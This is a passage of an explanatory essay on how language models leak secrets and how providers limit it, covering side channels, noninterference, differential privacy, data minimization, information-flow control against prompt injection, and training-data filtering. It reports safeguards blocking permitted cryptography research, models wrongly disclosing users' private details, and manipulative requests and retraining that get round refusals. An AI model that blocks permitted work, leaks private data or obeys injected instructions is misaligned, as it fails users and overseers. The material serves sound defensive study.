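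The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI responded by adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed reply, so that its size no longer matches the token's length. Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar padding, and xAI also fixed the problem. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. McDonald and Bar Or measured three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models:

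| Defense | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Extra fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. Microsoft considers the risk from its padded service no longer practical, even though the score is still near 93%. At similar scores, between 91% and 94%, two unprotected models had a projected precision of only 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct one, when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. The padding probably prevents mass surveillance with these classifiers, but it may do less against an eavesdropper who already suspects one person and can watch many of their conversations.

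Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would give stronger protection, but it would use more data and slow down replies. Lampson called this masking. Sending the whole reply at once would hide the lengths of individual tokens, though its total size would still show how long the reply was.

Timing can also reveal one customer's prompts to another. Some services save work by reusing calculations when two prompts begin the same way, which makes the second reply faster. Xinyao Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could send test prompts and infer from the faster replies what other customers had asked. A provider could prevent this by never reusing one customer's calculations for another.

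Streaming also makes filtering harder, because a classifier that checks a reply as it streams can stop the next token but can't remove the ones already on the user's screen. The service could hold back each group of tokens until the classifier has checked it. This would also make the packets less informative, but users would wait longer for the first words.

### Which channels engineering can close

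A provider can make packet sizes independent of the conversation without changing the reply. It can also stop leaks through shared calculations, and through encrypted reasoning that passes through a customer's computer, without changing the reply. Closing these channels uses more bandwidth or storage, or slows the service, and the provider can decide how much of this to accept. Withholding token probabilities is a less clear case because some developers use them, though most chatbot users would not miss them.

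Engineers can't treat the answer in the same way. An operator writes a system prompt to change the model's replies, and an observer can use those changes to reconstruct the prompt. Reasoning also improves an answer by changing it, so hiding the reasoning trace doesn't remove its effects from the answer. If a support assistant's replies were the same whatever the customer's record contained, the record would be safe, but the assistant couldn't tell the customer where their order was.

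## Guarantees against leakage and what they cost

Testing can reveal that a safeguard leaks but can't prove that it will withstand an observer with a better method. A guarantee needs a proof that no observer can learn more than a stated amount. Such proofs exist for some systems, but each guarantee limits how much useful information anyone can get from the system.

### Noninterference

The strictest guarantee is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced to give security rules a mathematical foundation. It divides a system's users into domains. One domain doesn't interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. For a support assistant, the operator who loads a secret code belongs to one domain, and a stranger typing into the chat window belongs to another.

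Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the definition as an equation. Let α be any sequence of actions that the system has processed, and let a be the observer's next action. To form purge(α), delete from α every action by a domain that must not interfere with the observer. In slightly simplified notation, the system is secure if, for every α and every a,

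test(α, a) = test(purge(α), a),

where test(α, a) is the output that the observer gets from action a after the system has processed α. Suppose the operator loads the code 47, the stranger asks about opening hours, and the stranger then asks for a random number. Purging removes the loading of the code, so the random number must be the same as if the operator had never loaded one. Rushby's equation describes machines that always respond to the same actions in the same way. A language model draws its tokens at random, so the natural extension is that every possible reply must have the same probability with the code as without it.

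Earlier security rules specified who could read which file. Rushby notes that it was easy to build systems that obeyed the letter of such rules and were still obviously insecure. Noninterference specifies the result and leaves the mechanism open. It also gives engineers a way to prove that a conventional program is secure, because Goguen and Meseguer showed that three conditions on single steps are enough:

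- If two states of the machine look alike to the observer, they produce the same outputs for the observer.
- If two states look alike to the observer, they still look alike after the same action.
- An action by a forbidden domain leaves the machine looking the same to the observer.

Engineers have little hope of proving that these conditions hold for a language model with a secret in its context, because the secret is an input to the computation of every output token.

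The guarantee is exact, and it rules out any answer that needs the secret. Running the model twice, once with the secret and once without, and comparing the replies doesn't remove this limit. If the replies match, the operator can send either. If they differ, the operator has to send the one written without the secret, because sending the other, or refusing, would reveal the difference. The user therefore always gets the reply written without the secret, so the run with the secret is unnecessary.

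Useful systems usually need an exception. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts the body of each message before it enters a network but leaves the address unencrypted so that the network can deliver the message. The side that holds the plain messages therefore influences what the network receives. Rushby's version of noninterference requires this influence to pass only through the encryption unit and the address bypass. Military systems can similarly let a trusted component, called a downgrader, release information from a higher level of secrecy to a lower one. Rushby treats what these components must do as a separate problem. An output filter is in the same position as the bypass, because a proof could establish that every reply passes through the filter but not that the filter removes the secret.

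### Making replies independent of a secret

An operator can come close to noninterference for short numbers. If an assistant takes its random numbers from a separate program that has no access to the code, the code doesn't affect how likely each number is. The assistant must then pass on every number unchanged, including one that matches the code, and any words around the numbers must come from a fixed template.

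Checking that a model's own random numbers are independent of the code is harder. A two-digit number should appear about once in a hundred draws, and measuring that frequency with a typical error of 10% takes about 10,000 draws. Repeating this for each of the 100 possible codes takes a million draws. With four digits, the same precision takes about a million draws for each of 10,000 codes, or 10 billion. Even then, the test would measure only how often each number appears, so it would miss any effect of the code on the order of the numbers or the length of the reply.

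A failed attack doesn't prove that a model's replies are independent of the hidden context either. Fairoze and colleagues describe leakage as a game in which an observer prompts a model k times, reads the replies, and guesses whether some statement about the hidden context is true. The observer's best strategy is to calculate how probable the replies would be if the statement were true and if it were false, and choose the case that makes them more probable. Real observers have to estimate these probabilities from samples, so one who does no better than chance may just have poor estimates. Fairoze and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on what someone with access to the model's internals could extract.

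No known method makes a model's free text independent of a secret that remains in its context. The operator can't list all the possible texts, let alone correct the probability of each one for every possible secret.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, permits a small leak about each person in exchange for useful statistics about everyone. It compares two databases that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two such databases and any set S of possible outputs,

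P(output in S, given one database) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given the other).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0, every output is as likely with one record as with the other. Glukhov and colleagues explain that, in practice, an operator meets the definition by adding a controlled amount of noise to the data or the answers.

For example, a company might ask 10,000 employees whether they want a transfer, and have each one use a random device in private to decide whether to answer truthfully, with a 75% chance, or falsely. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who wants a transfer as from someone who doesn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. If a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular employee wants a transfer, a "yes" raises that to 25%. The company can still estimate how many employees want a transfer. If 10% do, about 30% will say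 yes, and the company can work back from 30% to 10% with a typical error of less than one percentage point. With only 100 employees, the typical error would be about nine points.

This guarantee holds whatever the manager or any other observer believed beforehand. One answer can multiply or divide the odds by at most three. The limits on separate answers add up, so two independently randomized answers from the same employee allow a total ε of 2.2, or up to a ninefold change in the odds.

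Differential privacy suits one person's record among many, because the useful answer hardly depends on any one record. It doesn't suit a single fact. If a support assistant's only secret is a two-digit code, every reply must be almost as likely under one code as under another, which is nearly noninterference. Differential privacy also doesn't suit dangerous knowledge. A method for making a poison may appear in hundreds of documents, so a model could explain the method and still satisfy the definition, because removing any one person's documents from the training data would make little difference to the model.

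### Counting the possible replies

The simplest way to limit leakage is to restrict the number of possible replies, which requires no added noise. If a system can give only M different replies, the text of each reply leaks at most log₂(M) bits on average, because it can reveal only which of at most M groups the secret belongs to.

An assistant with eight approved replies can leak at most log₂(8) = 3 bits per answer. Two answers can distinguish at most 64 codes, so a user needs at least three answers to be sure of identifying any of the 100 two-digit codes. With only one possible reply, the limit is log₂(1) = 0, and the assistant's text satisfies noninterference.

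The limit is an average, so one reply can exceed it. A login page with two possible responses, "right" and "wrong," leaks at most 1 bit on average, but a stranger who guesses a two-digit code correctly learns all 6.64 bits. A related limit, also an average, is that one answer can multiply the observer's chance of naming the secret by at most M, the number of possible responses. On the login page, a 1% chance can therefore rise to at most 2%.

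Like differential privacy, this guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows. It also holds if someone deliberately built the model to leak, because it depends only on the number of possible replies, M. But M has to include refusals and error messages, and the limit covers only the text. If the user can also distinguish four response times, another 2 bits can leak.

For free text, the limit is too high to be useful. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 100-token reply could carry more than 1,600 bits. The operator can lower the limit only by approving a smaller set of possible replies, which works for an assistant that reports order status but not for one that explains a contract.

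### An allowance for forbidden information

A public model needs to answer many questions at length while giving little help with forbidden ones. Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee for this case, called information censorship. It uses their leakage measure, which weights the gain in an observer's probability for a forbidden answer by the final probability. The provider chooses an allowance L and a number of exchanges k. The system satisfies the guarantee if

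average of Σ p(after) × log₂[p(after)/p(before)] ≤ L.

The sum is over the forbidden answers to a malicious question, and the average is over all the sets of replies the system might give. The inequality has to hold for any k questions the observer might ask and for every set of starting beliefs in a collection the provider specifies.

Only forbidden answers count toward the allowance. If an observer asks how to make a poison and becomes convinced of a method that doesn't work, the system has used none of its allowance. Shannon's measure would count this as information gained. Glukhov and colleagues exclude it because a provider has no reason to worry about a malicious user who is confidently wrong, but a system could therefore stay within the allowance by misleading people.

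Checking every possible series of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues start with a limit on each reply. The rule that enforces it can't depend on earlier replies, because a user can always open a new conversation. If each reply leaks at most ℓ bits, they prove that k replies leak at most

k × ℓ + a term for the dependence between replies.

The extra term measures how much the replies reveal about one another to somebody who already knows the forbidden answer. It is zero if the forbidden answer determines every reply, or if the replies are independent of one another once that answer is fixed. In those cases the combined limit is the sum of the separate limits.

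The leakages from separate replies don't add up in the payroll example, where subtracting one total from another revealed Priya's salary. If salaries follow a bell curve and the user knows none of them, the total for all twelve designers reveals only about 0.06 bits about Priya's. The total for the eleven at head office reveals nothing about it, because it doesn't include her. The sum is 0.06 bits, yet the two totals together reveal her salary exactly. Someone who already knew her salary could calculate either total from the other, so the replies are strongly dependent and the extra term, which the simple sum omits, is large.

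### Answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that enforces a limit on each reply. They adapted it from randomized response, a survey technique that protects people's answers to sensitive questions, much like the company's survey about transfers. With probability t, the system sends the model's reply. Otherwise it sends a safe text, such as an empty string. The probability is

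t = (allowance per reply) / (worst-case leakage of one reply),

or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1.

Suppose the provider allows a total of 0.2 bits over 10 questions, and the separate limits add up. Each question then has an allowance of 0.02 bits. If the worst possible reply would leak 2 bits, t = 0.02/2, so the model may answer only 1% of the time. Other settings give these results:

| Total allowance | Questions | Worst case per reply | Share of questions answered |
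|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits | 10 | 2 bits | 1% |
| 0.2 bits | 10 | 0.5 bits | 4% |
| 2 bits | 10 | 2 bits | 10% |
| 0.2 bits | 100 | 2 bits | 0.1% |

Even if each question has only a 1% chance of getting a real reply, someone who asks ten has about a 9.6% chance of getting at least one, which may leak the full 2 bits. The guarantee holds only on average, because most attackers get nothing. This may be acceptable for a weapon that takes many steps to build, but it is poor protection for a password that a single reply could reveal. The limit of ten questions must also be shared by everyone who might pool their replies, or an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

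The proof assumes that the safe texts leak nothing, which is true if chance alone decides when the system sends one. If the model sometimes gave an empty reply because of what the secret was, users could learn about the secret from those replies, as they could from the salary auditor's refusals.

### What honest users lose

If an empty reply is worthless, answering 1% of questions gives honest users 1% of the model's normal value. A better mechanism might waste less, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit for every mechanism that satisfies information censorship. What an honest user can learn from one reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

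- the allowance;
- the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- the information that the reply gives about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

The limit applies for every forbidden question, so the one most closely related to the honest user's question matters most.

For example, suppose a network administrator wants to know which of 16 equally likely algorithms has a serious weakness, in order to replace it. The answer contains 4 bits of information. An attacker wants the same answer in order to exploit the weakness, so knowing the attacker's answer would leave no uncertainty about the administrator's. With an allowance of 0.02 bits, the administrator can learn almost nothing beyond the last amount in the list, and could use up that amount by becoming more confident in the wrong algorithm. If the administrator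 instead asked which of 16 file formats to use, knowing the weak algorithm would not help, and the limit would allow all 4 bits.

The theorem gives a maximum, and users may get less. It shows that better engineering can't remove the conflict when honest and malicious users need the same knowledge.

### Unknown observers and worst cases

To use information censorship, a provider has to specify what observers might already believe, which nobody knows. This choice can greatly change how often the model is allowed to answer. Suppose a model truthfully answers an ordinary chemistry question, and the answer rules out half of the possible methods for making a poison. For a novice who considers 1,000 methods equally likely, the probability of the right one rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a weighted leakage of 0.002 bits. For an expert with only two equally likely methods left, it rises from 50% to 100%,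 a weighted leakage of 1 bit. With an allowance of 0.02 bits per reply, the model could always answer if the provider considered only the novice, but only 2% of the time if the provider also considered the expert.

A guarantee that leaves out the expert gives no protection against the person most able to cause harm, but if it covers every imaginable expert, almost any fact might be the last one somebody needs. A provider could use a small model to simulate a typical attacker, as Glukhov and colleagues did in their experiments, but that gives an estimate for only one attacker. Differential privacy and the limit on the number of replies avoid this problem because they restrict how the system behaves without assuming anything about what the observer believes. However, they don't distinguish dangerous information from harmless information, so they restrict harmless information too.

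A worst-case limit may also be far too strict. The randomized mechanism treats every reply as if it might leak 2 bits, even a reply about poetry. A provider could calculate the worst case separately for each question, so that questions about poetry always got an answer. The provider would have to decide whether to withhold an answer without looking at it, as a simulatable auditor does, or each blank would be evidence about the text it replaced. But a classifier could only estimate the worst case for questions in ordinary language, so the guarantee would be no more reliable than the classifier.

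Providers have so far preferred safeguards without proven limits on leakage. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers refuse about one ordinary exchange in 2,000, while the randomized mechanism in the example would refuse 99 in 100. This preference is sensible for most uses, but it means a provider has to learn from attacks how much its system leaks.

### The restrictions on cryptography help

Restricting dangerous knowledge can greatly hamper honest users who need it, even when the restriction doesn't guarantee against leakage. In December 2026, AI companies began to restrict help with breaking cryptography. In a joint statement that Anthropic published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do, and because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies expect to finish moving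 their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so many systems would still be exposed if an attack became public sooner.

The US government had also asked the companies to pause their research. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused it. According to the same article, one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

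Restrictions on customers followed on December 8, when Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* barred them from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security relies. New safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 block such research, including attacks on post-quantum algorithms, for all customers, even those in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Customers should still be able to add encryption to an app, find bugs in cryptographic code and replace outdated settings. But Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity.

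Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or about one in 17,000. That rate is reassuring for most customers, but it doesn't show how many cryptographers lose help. If one session in 10,000 involved cryptographic research, the safeguards could interrupt more than half of those sessions without exceeding the estimate.

Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions could be catastrophic for public research in cryptography. Grubbs reports that models have refused to give colleagues ordinary academic help that the models would have given weeks earlier. Defenders need the models' help to understand what a new attack means, find the systems it affects, compare the alternatives and design replacements. Restrictions could therefore slow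 the repairs that the companies and the government want made quickly.

The joint statement supports part of this criticism. It defends the companies' research on the grounds that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Researchers outside the companies have the same reason to attack a new design. Yet the safeguards cover attacks on the post-quantum algorithms that everyone is supposed to adopt. The statement also endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

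The companies still have a stronger case for refusing to help here than they would for textbook chemistry. A new attack on a widely used algorithm is unpublished, and weaker models may be unable to find it, so refusing could delay an attacker. The length of the delay depends on how soon other laboratories, including foreign ones, reach the same ability. Nobody outside the companies can estimate this well while the findings are secret.

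Grubbs's long-term predictions, such as American cryptographers moving to Europe or to AI companies where their work would be secret, and talented students choosing other countries, are also hard to test. Grubbs expects companies such as Google and Oracle to negotiate access to less restricted models, while start-ups and independent researchers go without. This is easier to believe, because the government is already considering who should be exempt. Grubbs cites a Reuters report that the NSA was weighing security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted research and limits on what commercial users could do.

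## Keeping the secret from the model or from the user

Filters and leakage allowances are both designed for a model that holds the secret and a user who may ask it anything. An operator can instead keep the secret out of the model or answer only people it trusts. The first approach gives noninterference for whatever stays out, because a reply can't depend on information the model never received. But the model can't use that information either, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will need. The second approach gives trusted users the full answer, but someone has to decide which users to trust.

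### Giving the assistant less

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to book a doctor's appointment. The assistant has access to her calendar, phone number and list of medicines, but also to her tax return and her letters to her landlord. Data minimization means passing on only what the task requires, so the assistant would leave out the tax return and the letters.

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues at Google (2024) described an early design for this in *AirGapAgent*. It uses two models. The first, called the minimizer, reads Maya's request and selects the relevant data before the clinic has sent anything. The second talks to the clinic and has only that selection. If someone at the clinic invents an emergency and demands her Social Security number, the second model may try to comply, but it doesn't have the number, and the minimizer, which does, never receives the story. If the clinic has a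 good reason to ask for something the minimizer left out, such as how much Maya exercises, the assistant can ask her for permission to share it.

The researchers tested the design on invented profiles with up to 26 details each, in tasks such as booking an appointment or arranging a job interview. Some of the requests for private data came with a false reason for sharing it. (One claimed that aliens would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age.) The table compares the design with a single model that had the whole profile:

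| Model | Design | Needed data shared | Private data withheld from a plain request | Private data withheld from a manipulative request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Single model | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4 | Single model | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | Single model | 87.1% | 88.9% | 34.8% |
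| AirGapAgent on Mistral Large | AirGapAgent | 83.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

With Gemini Ultra, the protection reduced the share of needed data that reached the other party by about ten percentage points. Gemini Ultra also labeled what was appropriate to share, so the test probably favored it. All these models are old, but the main benefit comes from the separation, which works the same way with newer ones.

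The minimizer depends on a precise description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, the share of private data withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6% on average. The share stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment but fell from 95.7% to 50% for film recommendations. Withholding a detail also doesn't hide it if a detail that is shared implies it, as an email address often implies a name.

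A minimizer can leak information through its choice of what to share. If it left out Maya's medical history only when the history contained something embarrassing, the omission would reveal that it did, like the salary auditor's refusals. AirGapAgent largely avoids this by first selecting which fields to share using only their names, not their contents. A second step then copies the permitted contents from the full profile, so a mistake there could still depend on what the profile contains.

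Assistants that remember past conversations need similar limits. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary between audiences, so that memories from interactions with one audience don't leak to another.

### Models judging what is relevant

Many assistants have no minimizer and instead put all their memories of a user into the context, relying on the model to mention only what is relevant. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CIMemories* with ten invented users, each with about 147 personal details. Models wrote messages for about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan. The average task called for about 7 of the details, while about 84 were clearly inappropriate to share.

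The first column of results below gives the share of details that a model disclosed where it shouldn't have at least once in five attempts at each task. The second gives the average share of needed details that it included.

| Model | Details wrongly disclosed at least once | Needed details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
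| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The rates in the first column are higher than the rates per message, because each detail was inappropriate in about 26 tasks on average, which gave a model about 130 chances to disclose it. If all details were equally likely to be disclosed, GPT-5's 25.1% would mean a chance of about 0.2% per message. But an assistant writes many messages, so the share of details it has disclosed grows with use. GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each.

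Some messages shared obviously irrelevant information. One told a college's financial aid office about a change in blood pressure medicine, and another told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. More often, models chose the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, along with 14% of those it didn't need.

Stricter instructions made GPT-5 disclose less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Reasoning before answering helped one Qwen3 model make fewer wrong disclosures with almost no loss of completeness. When Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the needed details constant and added irrelevant ones, wrong disclosures rose and completeness didn't change. This supports removing irrelevant memories before the model writes. But if the minimizer is a language model, it has to make the same judgment about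 relevance. Separating it from the conversation protects it from manipulation but doesn't improve that judgment.

The *CIMemories* benchmark has weaknesses. It took its labels from GPT-5, which answered as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and it counted only the cases on which all three agreed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) argues that much of the published data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that many memories make sense only alongside others. The judge also counted a detail as disclosed only if the message stated it explicitly and in full, so it would miss the indirect traces that Fairoze and colleagues' decoder detected.

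Newer models may be better at judging what to share, but further training can make them worse at it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the benchmark to show that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start sharing private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Labels that follow the data

Unlike minimization, which limits what enters the context, information-flow control lets the data in and limits where anything derived from it may go. Each piece of data carries a label, and software outside the model checks the labels before the assistant acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes such a system, called FIDES.

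One kind of label lists who may read the data. Maya's might be:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Phone number | Maya, the clinic, her employer |
| Test results | Maya, the clinic |
| Calendar | Maya |

When the assistant combines data, only people allowed to read every part may read the result. A message based on the phone number and the test results can therefore go to the clinic but not to the employer. A message based on the calendar can go only to Maya, so the assistant can't ask the clinic for an appointment on Tuesday at three if it used her calendar to choose the time.

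These restrictions spread quickly because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a model used, so the system has to assume the model used all of them. Once the calendar is in the context, even a "Good morning" message carries the calendar's label. Researchers call this label creep.

FIDES reduces label creep by keeping restricted data in variables, which the main model can pass along by name without reading. If Maya asks the assistant to forward a letter to the clinic, the main model can do so without reading it. When the task depends on what a variable contains, a separate model with no access to tools can read it and answer in a fixed format. It could report whether Tuesday at three is free, and the operator could allow that one answer to reach the clinic. Each yes or no carries at most one bit, but an assistant that checks forty half-hour slots for the clinic may reveal Maya's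 full availability that week.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, to stop prompt injection. If the main model has read an untrusted email, for example, the rules can prevent it from making a payment. Costa and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of successful injections in a separate test:

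| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut completed tasks from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised that to 50%. Its advantage over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 points with GPT-4o to 16 with OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better. But a stronger model can't recover all the losses, because many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. The losses that Costa and colleagues describe came mainly from the rules about trust, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much keeping secrets reduces task completion.

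The guarantee covers data that goes directly into a message or another action, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's decisions. If the assistant contacts the clinic only when Maya's test results are abnormal, anyone who notices the contact learns something about the results, even if the message contains only her name and phone number. Costa and colleagues accept this leakage because full noninterference would forbid nearly all public actions once the agent had read anything secret. The guarantee also excludes leaks through timing and packet sizes.

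Later systems cover more of these inferences. In *SPA* (2026), an action that depends on confidential data takes on that data's label, so the assistant could contact only people allowed to see the test results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for programs that call language models, but the proof doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Tools without labels are a practical obstacle. *APPA* (2026) tracks data from such tools as unresolved until a check assigns it a label, and its guarantee assumes that the check never assigns too loose a label.

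### Dropping labels that did not matter

Label creep would be a smaller problem if a system could ignore data that had no influence on the answer. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Suppose an assistant's context contains a clinic's public web page and Maya's private diary, and someone asks for the clinic's opening hours. The procedure is:

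1. Generate an answer from both documents.
2. Calculate how probable that answer would be with the diary removed.
3. If it is nearly as probable, generate a new answer from the web page alone and label it public.
4. Otherwise, keep the private label.

If the test in the second step is wrong, the diary's contents still stay out of the public answer, because the new answer comes only from the web page. But the diary affects whether a public answer appears, so a blocked reply can reveal something about the diary, just as it can reveal something about a secret when an operator compares replies written with and without it.

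In a test with 14 documents per question, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. Asking the Llama 2 models which documents had influenced them worked for at most 13%. A second test used pairs of news articles, one more trustworthy than the other. Only 647 of 3,465 questions allowed a better label than the cautious rule gives. With the right articles available, the method found the better label for 39% to 57% of those questions, depending on the model. Better tracking therefore helps only when the answer doesn't need the restricted data.

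*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem. It suggests, as one direction, replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Such labels would measure leakage much as Shannon's bits do, but they would be only as reliable as the estimates.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

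Neither approach helps with knowledge that a model acquired in training. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents before training. Removing them matters most for open models, because people who download a model can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, and they measured this knowledge with biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. A program first searched every document for terms on a list and passed any document with at least two of them to a small classifier. This screening took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

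A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training data. In the final stage of training, it removed 9.4% of the documents, while the version with the classifier removed 5%. The classifier therefore rated nearly half of the documents that the stricter version removed at that stage as harmless.

The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but the models would be less helpful to students and doctors who want help with the excluded biology.

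The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers for about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Earlier safeguards of that kind generally failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This is probably because circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that is still in the model, whereas a filtered model has to learn it. Someone with enough text and computing power could still teach it to a filtered model.

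The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the abstract in the context. Circuit breaking prevented this. Combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone, but no combination held up when the researchers retrained the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. They point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it without the model. This weakness is therefore most serious when the model can explain or apply material that the person couldn't.

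### Working out what is missing

A model might also infer a missing fact from the training data that remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then report that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or seeing examples in its context. In other experiments, models that had seen only the results of coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could define the function.

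The models in these experiments had to infer one simple fact from many clean hints, which is easier than assembling a laboratory method from stray remarks in millions of documents. The later results from *Deep Ignorance* are reassuring on this point, because its filtered models scored near chance on the missing biology even though they still had a vast amount of text to learn from. But those models were small even for 2025, and the questions tested factual recall more than reasoning.

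Much stronger models now solve problems whose answers nobody has published. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, for example, have found cryptographic weaknesses. Removing papers about known attacks from the training data would not reliably prevent such discoveries. A developer would have to remove the mathematics needed to make them, which would leave the model much less useful to mathematicians and engineers.

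### Answering only people who can prove who they are

A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied to it, which may be an advantage for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only when talking to trusted users. A trusted virologist could then get help that draws on the material, but an anonymous user could not extract it with any prompt because the model would not have it.

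Providers can also relax their filters for approved people. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for customers whose security work the company's safeguards might otherwise block. An attack a defender wants to test looks the same in a transcript as one a criminal wants to use, so a filter that checks only the text has little basis for treating them differently. The customer's identity gives the provider another basis for deciding what to allow.

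It also offers a way around Glukhov and colleagues' limit on what honest users can learn. The network administrator who needs the name of the weak algorithm can receive it if the provider no longer counts the administrator as a possible attacker. The guarantee then depends on the identity check and on the administrator keeping the answer secret.

Suppose 10,000 honest researchers and ten attackers apply, and the provider approves 90% of the researchers and 10% of the attackers. It wrongly turns away 1,000 researchers and gives one attacker full access. That might be acceptable for routine security testing, but it would be a poor result for a secret that can cause harm if it leaks even once. Stricter checks would lower the chance of approving an attacker but turn away more researchers. Checking applicants' identities also doesn't establish what they intend, and an attacker can steal an approved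 account.

Such checks are likely to reject some kinds of honest applicants more often than others. An independent researcher, or a student in a country that the provider distrusts, may lack the contract, corporate address and lawyer that a large company can supply. Grubbs expects this to happen to people seeking help with cryptography. Rejecting them also harms others, because outsiders often find flaws that a system's owners have missed.

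Another objection is about who should decide. A company knows its models best, but it has commercial reasons to favor large customers and refuse competitors. A government can consult intelligence the company lacks, but it may want to keep some attacks for its own use. The NSA is reportedly interested in security clearances for AI-assisted research, which would move part of the decision from companies to the state.

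Published criteria and a right of appeal would make these decisions fairer, but they could also leak information. If a provider lists the subjects it has closed even to verified experts, as Anthropic did with attacks on cryptography, outsiders learn which subjects it considers dangerous. A vaguer list would reveal less, but it would also make it harder for a rejected researcher to appeal.
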